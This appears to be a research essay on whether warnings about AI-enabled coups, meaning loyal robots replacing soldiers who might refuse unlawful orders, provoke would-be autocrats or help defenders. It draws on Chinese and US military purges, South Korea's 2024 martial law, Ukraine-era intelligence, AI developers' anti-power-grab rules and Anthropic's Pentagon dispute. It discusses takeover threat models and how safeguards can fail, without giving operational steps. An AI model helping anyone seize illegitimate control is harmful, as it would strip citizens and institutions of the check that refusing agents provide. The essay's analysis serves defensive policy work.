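China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed so many commanders that the country's highest military body is almost empty. In January 2026, the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, second only to Xi in the military command, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. In June, Xi's government removed six other generals from the legislature, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*. On August 28, Zhang Youxia and Liu lost their seats on the seven-member state Central Military Commission, which left only Xi and one other active member, according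 to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

The Communist Party expelled both men on September 21. The official reasons were corruption, forming factions and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party", according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Two days later, the military's newspaper wrote that their punishment had "eliminated a major hidden political danger". The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) took this to mean that the two men had challenged the party's control of the armed forces.

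This fits the definition of a purge, since the government cited doubts about loyalty as a reason. Observers had long seen Zhang Youxia as Xi's closest military ally, and he and Liu were the only members of the commission with combat experience. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, quotes unnamed insiders who expected the government to bring corruption charges to distract from a power struggle. Li writes for the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Communist Party, so this claim needs better support. Corruption may also have been a real problem, because courts have given two former defense ministers suspended death sentences for graft.

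Chinese officials have not mentioned robots in explaining the purge, which is part of a wider crackdown on corruption that Xi ordered in 2012, long before the recent warnings. *Losing Humanity*, a human rights report, came out that same year, but nobody has suggested that it prompted the crackdown. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, estimated in February 2026 that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

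China has carried out a sweeping purge of its generals and makes most of the world's humanoid robots. A government preparing for robotic enforcement might do both, but an insecure leadership and an ambitious industrial policy would produce the same results without any connection between them. To link the purge to the robots, researchers would need evidence that Xi felt free to remove generals because he expected machines to replace their troops.

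### America's generals and admirals

In the United States, the largest group of prominent dismissals came before Forethought published its report. In February 2025, a few weeks into President Trump's second term, his administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Brown; the head of the navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti; the deputy head of the air force; and the top lawyers of the army and the air force. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) describes these and later departures.

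The lawyers matter most for obedience because they advise commanders on whether orders are legal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had previously called military lawyers "roadblocks". Replacing them could make officers less likely to refuse an unlawful order, with or without robots. It could also be an attempt to stop legal caution from getting in the way of fighting, as Hegseth presented it. Either explanation could be true even if nobody involved had read about the pre-automation window.

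The removals continued in October 2025, when Hegseth announced that Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led military operations in Latin America, would leave well before his term was expected to end. Weeks earlier, Holsey's command had begun attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The timing suggests that he may have objected to the attacks, but it doesn't prove it. General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, retired with immediate effect in April 2026, during the war with Iran. In October 2026, Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the military's chief planner. An anonymous source told ABC News that the reason was a lack of confidence.

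Hegseth also ordered deeper cuts, confirming on September 30, 2026, that the military would eliminate about 160 of its roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals, or 20 percent, by January 1, 2027. He called this "accountability and long overdue", according to ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). Some members of Congress called the cuts a purge and thought the military would need years to recover.

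Cutting posts to save money or shorten the chain of command would not count as a purge under the definition used here. Hegseth's other remarks make the motive less clear. He said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"*, 2026). This tests political attitude, which is closer to loyalty than to competence. But the remark concerns diversity programs and military culture, and he did not say that he wanted officers who would obey illegal orders.

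In the same speech, Hegseth announced a new command, under a four-star officer, to oversee the introduction of autonomous and robotic systems. He called this "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". The war with Iran is a simpler explanation for the robots than the single plan a suspicious listener could hear in the speech, to get rid of generals and bring in machines. Iranian drones had killed American troops and used up hundreds of expensive interceptor missiles. The army had also recently ordered a drone-warfare unit in Europe to become ordinary infantry again, which makes little sense if the goal is to replace soldiers quickly. Legislators from both parties asked the army to explain that order because they wanted more drones.

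### Remarks about controlling robots

Elon Musk came closest to describing robots as a source of power. On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, he asked whether he would have "at least a strong influence over that robot army" if the company built it. Newsio (2025) reported that he was arguing for a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, which would increase his share of the company.

Musk was talking about votes at Tesla. He wanted a stake of at least 20 percent, enough to keep control of its strategy without becoming too powerful, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. He did not mention soldiers, police or government. He had already written in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. That was more than a year before Forethought's report, so the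 report can't have given him the idea.

Musk's remark still matters for safeguards. He evidently believes that it matters who controls a large number of robots, and he used their future importance to ask for more control today. A chief executive who thinks this way doesn't need a researcher to tell them that robots will follow somebody's instructions. A head of state could make a similar argument for personal command of military robots.

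Foundation's founders speak more directly about replacing people. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, told Time that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". According to *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026), he wants Phantom to use any weapon that a person can. He argues that robots would spare soldiers' lives, a benefit Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2012. Pathak made a similar point about border guards, asking why people still had to be at the border if drones and watchtowers could do everything.

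Neither man presented obedience as an advantage of robots. But manufacturers' publicity could affect would-be autocrats more than researchers' warnings do, because manufacturers want to sell robots and will demonstrate them to officials in person. If researchers stopped writing about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police, companies like Foundation would still tell governments that machines can do soldiers' work.

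### War, prices and rivalry

Much of this record would probably exist even if nobody had warned about loyal robots. The war in Ukraine has shown armies how useful unmanned systems are and how many people they lose without them. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace research, puts Russia's dead and wounded at about 1.4 million and reports that Germany is struggling to recruit enough volunteers to reach its target of 260,000 soldiers. It also repeats the argument that China, Russia and Germany increasingly need fighting machines because they are short of people.

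Foundation sent two of its Phantom robots to the front in Ukraine, apparently the first humanoid robots in an active war, and they seem to be there for reconnaissance. Vision of Humanity expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight. A state that wanted machines to control its own population would have more use for robots that can search buildings and detain people than for robots that clear mines.

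Falling prices can also increase purchases without changing anyone's intentions. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree priced its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and a lighter model, the R1, at $5,900 in 2025. Suppose a police department would pay up to $50,000 for a robot that inspects suspicious packages. If the price falls from $75,000 to $40,000, the department goes from buying none to buying several. Someone who looked only at its purchases would think it had suddenly become interested in robots, although it had wanted one all along.

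Rivalry between states gives governments another reason to buy robots early. Chinese companies took close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. An American official who worried only about falling behind China would want to buy from domestic companies early to give them money and experience, and a would-be autocrat would want much the same contracts.

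Purchases made for these reasons are not early moves. But a government that automates because it can't find enough recruits will still depend less on soldiers afterward, and a later leader could take advantage of that.

### What racing would look like

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that governments were racing to secure control before safeguards arrived. The first is a sharp rise in purges or robot purchases after a widely read warning, beyond what wars, prices and elections could explain. The second is internal security forces getting capable robots before the army, or getting models suited to controlling crowds. The third is officials giving loyalty as a reason for buying robots, for example in a procurement document that lists the inability to refuse orders as an advantage.

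Forethought's report provides a convenient date for looking at the trend.

| Record | Before April 2025 | After April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese commanders | Crackdown since 2012; many removals from 2022 | Expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu |
| American commanders | Removal of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of the navy and top lawyers | Departure of the army chief; 20 percent cut in senior posts |
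| UBTech's full-size humanoids | About 3 sold in 2024 | 1,079 sold in 2025, including some before April |
| Robots for US border and immigration forces | Promises of robot dogs at the border | ICE's $1.3 million order; Foundation's presentation |

The dismissals in both countries began before Forethought published its report on coups in April 2025, so they show no clear break at that point. UBTech's sales rose enormously afterwards, but the company unveiled its Walker S2 model in July 2025 and began mass deliveries that November, which explains the rise better than the report does. Trump's return to office, the report's publication and the release of new robots all fell within about six months, so simply comparing the periods before and after April 2025 can't separate their effects.

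Researchers could learn more by comparing governments that heard a warning at different times. If a report on robots and coups got heavy press coverage in one country and almost none in a similar neighbor, and only the first country then moved its robot orders from the army to the police, the warning would be a more plausible cause. Researchers would still have to check whether the press covered the report because the government was already behaving suspiciously.

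There is little evidence that internal security forces are getting robots first. ICE is such a force, but the robots its tactical office bought are for detecting hazards, and their manufacturer forbids arming them. The Fangchenggang project may include crowd management and patrols, which are closer to what a would-be autocrat would want, but only as part of a trial that also covers customer service. The American military's new robotics command is a much larger commitment than either, and it is meant for fighting foreign wars.

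Officials have cited loyalty when dismissing people, but no known public document gives it as a reason for buying robots. China's accusation against Zhang Youxia and Liu explicitly concerns loyalty, and Hegseth's remark about "woke" generals is a weaker example. But governments have doubted their generals for centuries, and statistical studies suggest that rulers purge officers when they are too weak to resist. No known statement, memo or order connects dismissals to robots. Such evidence might be a minister's note that the government can dismiss a regiment because robots will soon do its work.

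How much this absence means depends on the country. A ruler with such a plan would want to keep it secret, and the Chinese government releases little about its military decisions. In the United States, Wriston and Chapin reported ICE's order three days after the agency signed it, even though the sum was tiny by federal standards. A large American purchase of armed police robots would be hard to hide for long, unless the government classified it or described the machines as army equipment.

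## What warnings have done for defenders

A warning, like news of a suspicious contract, protects people only if someone acts on it. The case for speaking openly therefore depends on warnings leading defenders to do something they would not otherwise have done. Defenders who succeed after a warning might have succeeded without it, so the claim that warnings help them needs the same scrutiny as the claim that publicity provokes would-be autocrats.

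### South Korea's warnings of martial law

In August 2024, opposition politicians in South Korea began publicly claiming that President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing martial law. He declared it on December 3. Several courts have since examined how the plan developed, which provides unusually good evidence about whether the warnings affected it.

The claims centered on Yoon's choice of Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general and the head of his security service, as defense minister. The Korea Times (2024) reported that at Kim's confirmation hearing on September 2, the legislator Park Sun-won pointed out that Yoon, Kim and the military's counterintelligence chief had all attended the same high school. Another legislator, Choo Mi-ae, suspected that Kim would give important posts to loyalists. Kim dismissed these claims as false propaganda. He asked whether the military would even follow an order to impose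 martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024).

There was little public evidence that Yoon was planning martial law. In Daum's *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024), a Korea Herald reporter called the claims unsupported. The opposition Democratic Party said it had sources, but the documents it cited dated from 2017, under an earlier president, and investigators had already found no illegal plot behind them. Yoon's spokesperson said martial law was "not even a consideration" and called the claims a ploy to build support for impeachment. In September, some of the legislators who had given the warning introduced bills to restrict the president's martial law powers, but these had not passed by December.

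On the night of the declaration, the Democratic Party summoned its members to the National Assembly, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, asked the public by video to come and protect the assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily. Police blocked the entrances, so some legislators climbed over the walls. Nearly 300 soldiers stormed the parliament, some arriving by helicopter, the assembly's secretary general said in a briefing reported by Michigan Public (2024). To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law* describes how staff piled furniture against the doors and some sprayed fire extinguishers to keep the soldiers back. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after the declaration.

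Yoon had ordered commanders to break down the assembly's doors and drag out the people inside. The Constitutional Court found that the assembly could vote quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders refused orders outright.

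The court that convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 gave a more mixed account, summarized in The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*. Kim had only hinted at the plan to commanders, partly because he feared resistance. They believed they had to obey but hoped that what he described would never happen. The head of the assembly's police guard, whom the court convicted for restricting access, had quietly let some legislators in. Hesitation therefore did much to protect the vote, and a robotic force would not have hesitated unless somebody had designed it to question such orders.

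### Whether the warnings helped the assembly

Neither court attributed the quick vote to the warnings. The warnings may have helped, since the opposition had spent three months thinking about martial law and knew which rule to use against it. The criminal court noted that the assembly had acted faster than the plotters expected.

But the legislators had other reasons to be ready. The constitution let a majority of the assembly end martial law, and many older South Koreans remembered military rule. A film about the 1979 coup had sold more than 13 million cinema tickets since November 2023. Eighteen of the 190 legislators who voted belonged to Yoon's party, which had dismissed the warnings as baseless, so legislators didn't need to have believed the warnings to turn up.

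A majority required 151 of the assembly's 300 members, so the warnings decided the count only if at least 40 of the 190 members present would otherwise have stayed away or arrived too late. The warnings could also have helped by bringing out more of the crowd that slowed the soldiers, but no one has measured that. They seem to have helped somewhat, though the assembly would probably have won without them.

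In July 2025, only after the attempt, the assembly changed the law to bar soldiers and police from entering its premises during martial law without the speaker's permission. The earlier comparison of speaking and silence relied on the assumption that publicity makes a country more likely to adopt safeguards. South Korea's case offers little support for that assumption, because the warnings alone did not get a law passed. It offers somewhat more support for the idea that alert defenders can make an early move fail.

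### Whether the warnings hastened the plan

Prosecutors and judges disagree about when Yoon began preparing, which affects whether the warnings could have prompted him.

| Account | When preparations began | Could warnings from August 2024 have prompted them? |
|---|---|---|
| Special counsel, December 2025 | October 2023 at the latest | No |
| Drone trial, June 2026 | Yoon spoke of emergency powers in 2023 and sought a pretext from September 2024 | Not the idea, but possibly the timing |
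| Insurrection trial, February 2026 | Yoon decided on December 1, 2024 | The dates allow it, but the court gave other reasons |

The special counsel's team based its date for the start of preparations partly on hostile remarks Yoon had made since 2022, as the journalist Yoon Min-sik (2025) describes in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. The insurrection court found too little evidence that martial law had been planned for a year. It thought his remarks over meals could have been mere complaints, gave no weight to a retired commander's undated notebook, and considered the measures too crude to have been planned for long. In its view, Yoon had become fixated on the opposition's budget cuts and impeachments of officials.

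The drone trial concerned flights over Pyongyang in October 2024. The court found that Yoon and Kim had sent the drones to create a pretext for martial law by provoking North Korea. According to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026), Kim repeatedly ordered the operation to proceed over the objections of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026, but still found that he had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law.

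The warnings could have provoked an early move, since the search for a pretext began within weeks of the first public warnings, according to the court in the drone case. But the search also began around the time Kim became defense minister, which is a simpler explanation. Neither trial court named the warnings as a motive. The warnings may have had an indirect effect by worsening the conflict over impeachment, although that conflict was already bitter.

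The appeal in the insurrection case may settle the dates. The special counsel has challenged the decision to disregard the notebook, and the court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In *Private Use of Military Power, Betrayal of the People*, Jang (2026) expected the June ruling on the drones to influence how the appeals judges date Yoon's decision. If they accept the earlier date, the argument that his plan was provoked becomes very weak.

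### American intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

The United States had much better evidence for its warnings about Russia. In autumn 2021, American officials began sharing intelligence with allies about a possible invasion of Ukraine, and over the following months they made much of it public. They estimated that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops and said it was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext.

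Several allies remained doubtful, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24, 2022, and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had urged people not to panic. He later told the Washington Post that repeating the American warnings would have cost his country $7 billion a month.

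The intelligence released before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine helped governments prepare sanctions and made a staged pretext harder to believe. But the invasion itself explains much of the response. Germany did not agree to send weapons until two days after it began. It is hard to say how much slower the response would have been without the public warnings.

The warnings did not prevent the war, and there is no good evidence that they hastened it. News reports had mentioned February 16 as a possible date for the attack, which came eight days later. Russia had been massing troops for months and could invade regardless of what Washington published. Exposure takes away surprise, and a would-be autocrat who needs soldiers to go along with him before they understand what they are doing depends on surprise much more than an attacker who thinks he can win without it.

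### Rules that AI developers wrote

Researchers who warned that AI could help people seize power wanted developers to train their systems not to do so, and some developers have since published rules along these lines. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should behave. It forbids the models to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control, and asks them to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. It compares the models to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people needed to seize power in the past.

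This is close to the argument Forethought had published nine months earlier, which suggests that the warning had some influence. But the concern is older than Forethought's report, since OpenAI's 2018 charter had already committed the company to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The people who write these rules and the researchers who write the warnings also belong to a fairly small community, so similar wording can't show who persuaded whom.

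A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent of the constitution, rules out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life. These limits would cover many ways to entrench a ruler, but they are less direct than a rule against helping with a coup.

A published rule also offers limited protection, because a company can rewrite it and training may not make a model follow it in every situation. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but allows for specialized ones that do not fully fit it, and a model that a defense ministry commissions could be one of them. Forethought adds that government contracts often forbid a company to keep any data about how officials use its systems, so the company may never learn that someone has broken its rules.

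The rules still help defenders, because they give employees, journalists and legislators a public standard to check a company against. An honest company gives up little by following them, so they are probably the easiest safeguard to obtain. How quickly they appeared is therefore weak evidence of how quickly governments would accept limits on themselves.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

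Limits on how a government could use AI caused much more trouble. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require contractors to make their AI available for any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

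Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement preserved similar limits.

This dispute seems to fit Hadshar's worry that efforts to restrain power will provoke opposition, but the motives were less clear. Anthropic argued mainly that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, not that such weapons would obey a would-be autocrat. Its objection to domestic surveillance was closer to a concern about power. The department said it had no interest in unlawful surveillance and that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Many people who dislike Hegseth's methods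 could accept that principle.

There is also no sign that warnings about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police provoked the department. It wanted freedom to use software it had already bought. Forethought cites reports that Claude had been involved in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president and in choosing targets during the conflict with Iran. Unrestricted contracts would appeal to an aspiring autocrat, but also to an ordinary commander who did not want to ask a company's permission during a war.

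The dispute had mixed results for defenders. It showed that a supplier's refusal can be costly and that the government can turn to another supplier. But according to Forethought, it brought autonomous weapons and surveillance to Congress's attention. An open fight between a famous company and the Pentagon probably interested more legislators than years of essays about hypothetical coups.

### Limits on government use of AI

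Proposals for binding limits are much more common than laws. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Forethought's policy article, written after the Anthropic dispute began, calls American rules sparse. Autonomous weapons fall under a Defense Department directive that officials could withdraw at any time, and nothing specifically regulates the military's use of general-purpose AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes.

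Forethought proposes several measures that bear directly on the arrival of robots:

- Congress could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, and require several people to authorize certain uses.
- Technical restrictions could prevent weapons from operating inside the country.
- Agencies could have to keep complete records of how they use AI, and automated systems could report suspicious behavior to courts or congressional committees.
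- Whistleblowers in national security agencies could get a secure way to speak to Congress.

Its author thinks the best opportunity is the bills Congress passes every year for the military and intelligence agencies, because adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a separate law. Legislators may also want more oversight when the other party holds the presidency. But that incentive could reverse after the next election, so a law that depends on it may not last.

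An older case suggests that warnings can help produce a law. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control the next year. They were well placed to be heard because the bomb had already destroyed two cities and Congress had to decide who would control it. The United States likewise limited intelligence surveillance after a 1970s Senate investigation of real abuses, and South Korea changed its law after soldiers entered the assembly.

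In these cases, legislators acted after an event that everyone could see. Warnings may therefore be most useful for getting proposals ready before such an event, which is a more modest benefit than persuading a legislature in advance. But if the event is a successful seizure of power by someone with loyal robots, legislators may no longer be able to pass anything.

### Public and private warnings

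A private warning can also go to the person it concerns. In November 2021, the CIA director, William Burns, traveled to Moscow to tell Russian officials that the United States knew of their plans. Like the public warnings, this did not deter them. A private warning may discourage a hesitant would-be autocrat, but it does not help the officers and legislators who would have to resist.

A public warning can give those people common knowledge, but it reaches would-be autocrats at the same time. In coordinated disclosure, software researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before they tell the public, and they can set a deadline for going public. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The deadline pressures a maker that would otherwise ignore the report, and the delay gives an honest one time to prepare.

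Researchers who discover a new weakness in how military AI takes orders could do much the same. They could brief its developer, military lawyers and legislators from more than one party, propose a remedy, and publish after a fixed period. A leader who might exploit the weakness need not be among the first to hear about it. This works best for a technical weakness that a developer can fix, and would help little with warnings about the window in general.

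### Dates and forecasts

In August 2024, the legislator Kim Min-seok correctly warned of martial law. The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024) reported that on December 5, two days after Yoon's declaration, Kim said he was "100 percent certain" of a second one. No second declaration came. The assembly soon suspended Yoon from office, so nobody can know whether he would have tried again, but Kim's claim of certainty did not allow for such an intervention.

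Forecasters have published more careful estimates of coup risk. In the early 2010s, the political scientist Jay Ulfelder ranked countries each year by their risk of a coup, and a project called CoupCast later published monthly estimates. Most countries near the top of such lists have no coup that year, because coups are rare even in high-risk countries.

Suppose that 6 of 150 countries have a coup attempt in a typical year, the 4 percent rate mentioned earlier. A good forecast might identify 20 countries with a 15 percent risk each. Three of the six attempts would occur in those 20 countries. A newspaper that reported all 20 as facing an imminent coup would be wrong about 17 of them, even though the forecast was accurate.

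These forecasts also offer some evidence on whether predicting an event provokes it. For years, forecasters have publicly named governments that look weak, with no obvious surge of coups in those countries. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody seems to have compared similar countries with and without a published forecast, and plotters already knew more about their own army than they could learn from a statistical model. A forecast about robots could be more informative, especially for a ruler who has not followed the technology.

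A forecast for robots should therefore give a range and the reasons for it. It should not be too vague, because a legislature with no idea of the timing will turn to other issues. One solution is to tie safeguards to events rather than dates. For example, a law could require two separate authorities to approve orders once any security force acquires robots that can detain people. Legislators could pass it without agreeing on a year, and it would not give a would-be autocrat a new deadline for acting.

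### Safeguards and detailed scenarios

Hadshar advises people to prefer work that would be hard for a power-seeker to misuse. An audit for hidden loyalties helps defenders much more than it helps someone planning a takeover, but a detailed account of how a small group could seize control might help both. She also recommends less adversarial language, and considers "power concentration" less provocative than "power grabs".

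Forethought put coups in the title of its 2025 report, while its later policy article refers to responsible government deployment of AI and proposes a nonpartisan coalition that includes civil-liberties groups and defense experts. The article still explains the danger of a coup, but a legislator can support its record-keeping proposal without accusing a president of planning one.

The Korean warnings were much more personal. They named a minister and his school friends, so his allies could easily dismiss them as partisan. The names also made the warnings useful, because people knew whom to watch. A warning about a gap in the law would have been less exciting and perhaps easier for the governing party to accept. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) notes that the insurrection court later acknowledged such a gap in the constitution, which offers too few ways to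 resolve a deadlock between the president and the assembly.

Mild language can also hide a proposal's urgency. If the proposal never mentions that robots could replace soldiers who refuse orders, officials may treat it as routine paperwork and weaken it to save money. Writers can explain the danger in a sentence or two and spend the rest on the rule that would prevent it. They seldom need to describe which units a would-be autocrat should replace first or how he could hide the purchase.

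### One optimist can decide for everyone

Bakerlee and Alexanian pointed out that even careful writers may disagree about whether to publish a detail, and that it takes only one of them to publish it. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the value of acting decides for the group.

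For example, suppose that publishing a detail would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each researcher's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. One researcher then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would help. If ten researchers judge independently and each is free to publish, the chance that at least one publishes the detail is 82 percent. If they agree to follow a majority vote, the chance of publication falls to about 0.2 percent.

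Besides consultation, the three philosophers suggest giving some weight to others' decisions not to publish. A researcher with a new scenario about robotic police could ask a few colleagues, including someone who usually opposes publication. If another group has found the same scenario and kept quiet, its reasons are worth considering. Little of this applies to the basic idea of the window, which people have already published many times, but each new date or detailed method requires a separate decision about whether to publish.

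The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent and cancel out on average, but a group can also share a mistake. If publishing would do 1 unit of good but everyone tends to underestimate its value by 2 units, each person again has a 16 percent chance of favoring it. A majority vote then suppresses a useful warning 99.8 percent of the time, whereas the warning gets out 82 percent of the time if anyone can publish it alone.

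In September 2024, South Korea's governing party, the president's office and at least some of the press rejected the warnings of martial law. A panel drawn from them would probably have advised the opposition to keep quiet. Consultation is therefore most useful when the people consulted have different political loyalties and different things to lose, and when they give reasons as well as votes. A researcher who still disagrees with them can often publish the safeguard and leave out the detail that worries them.
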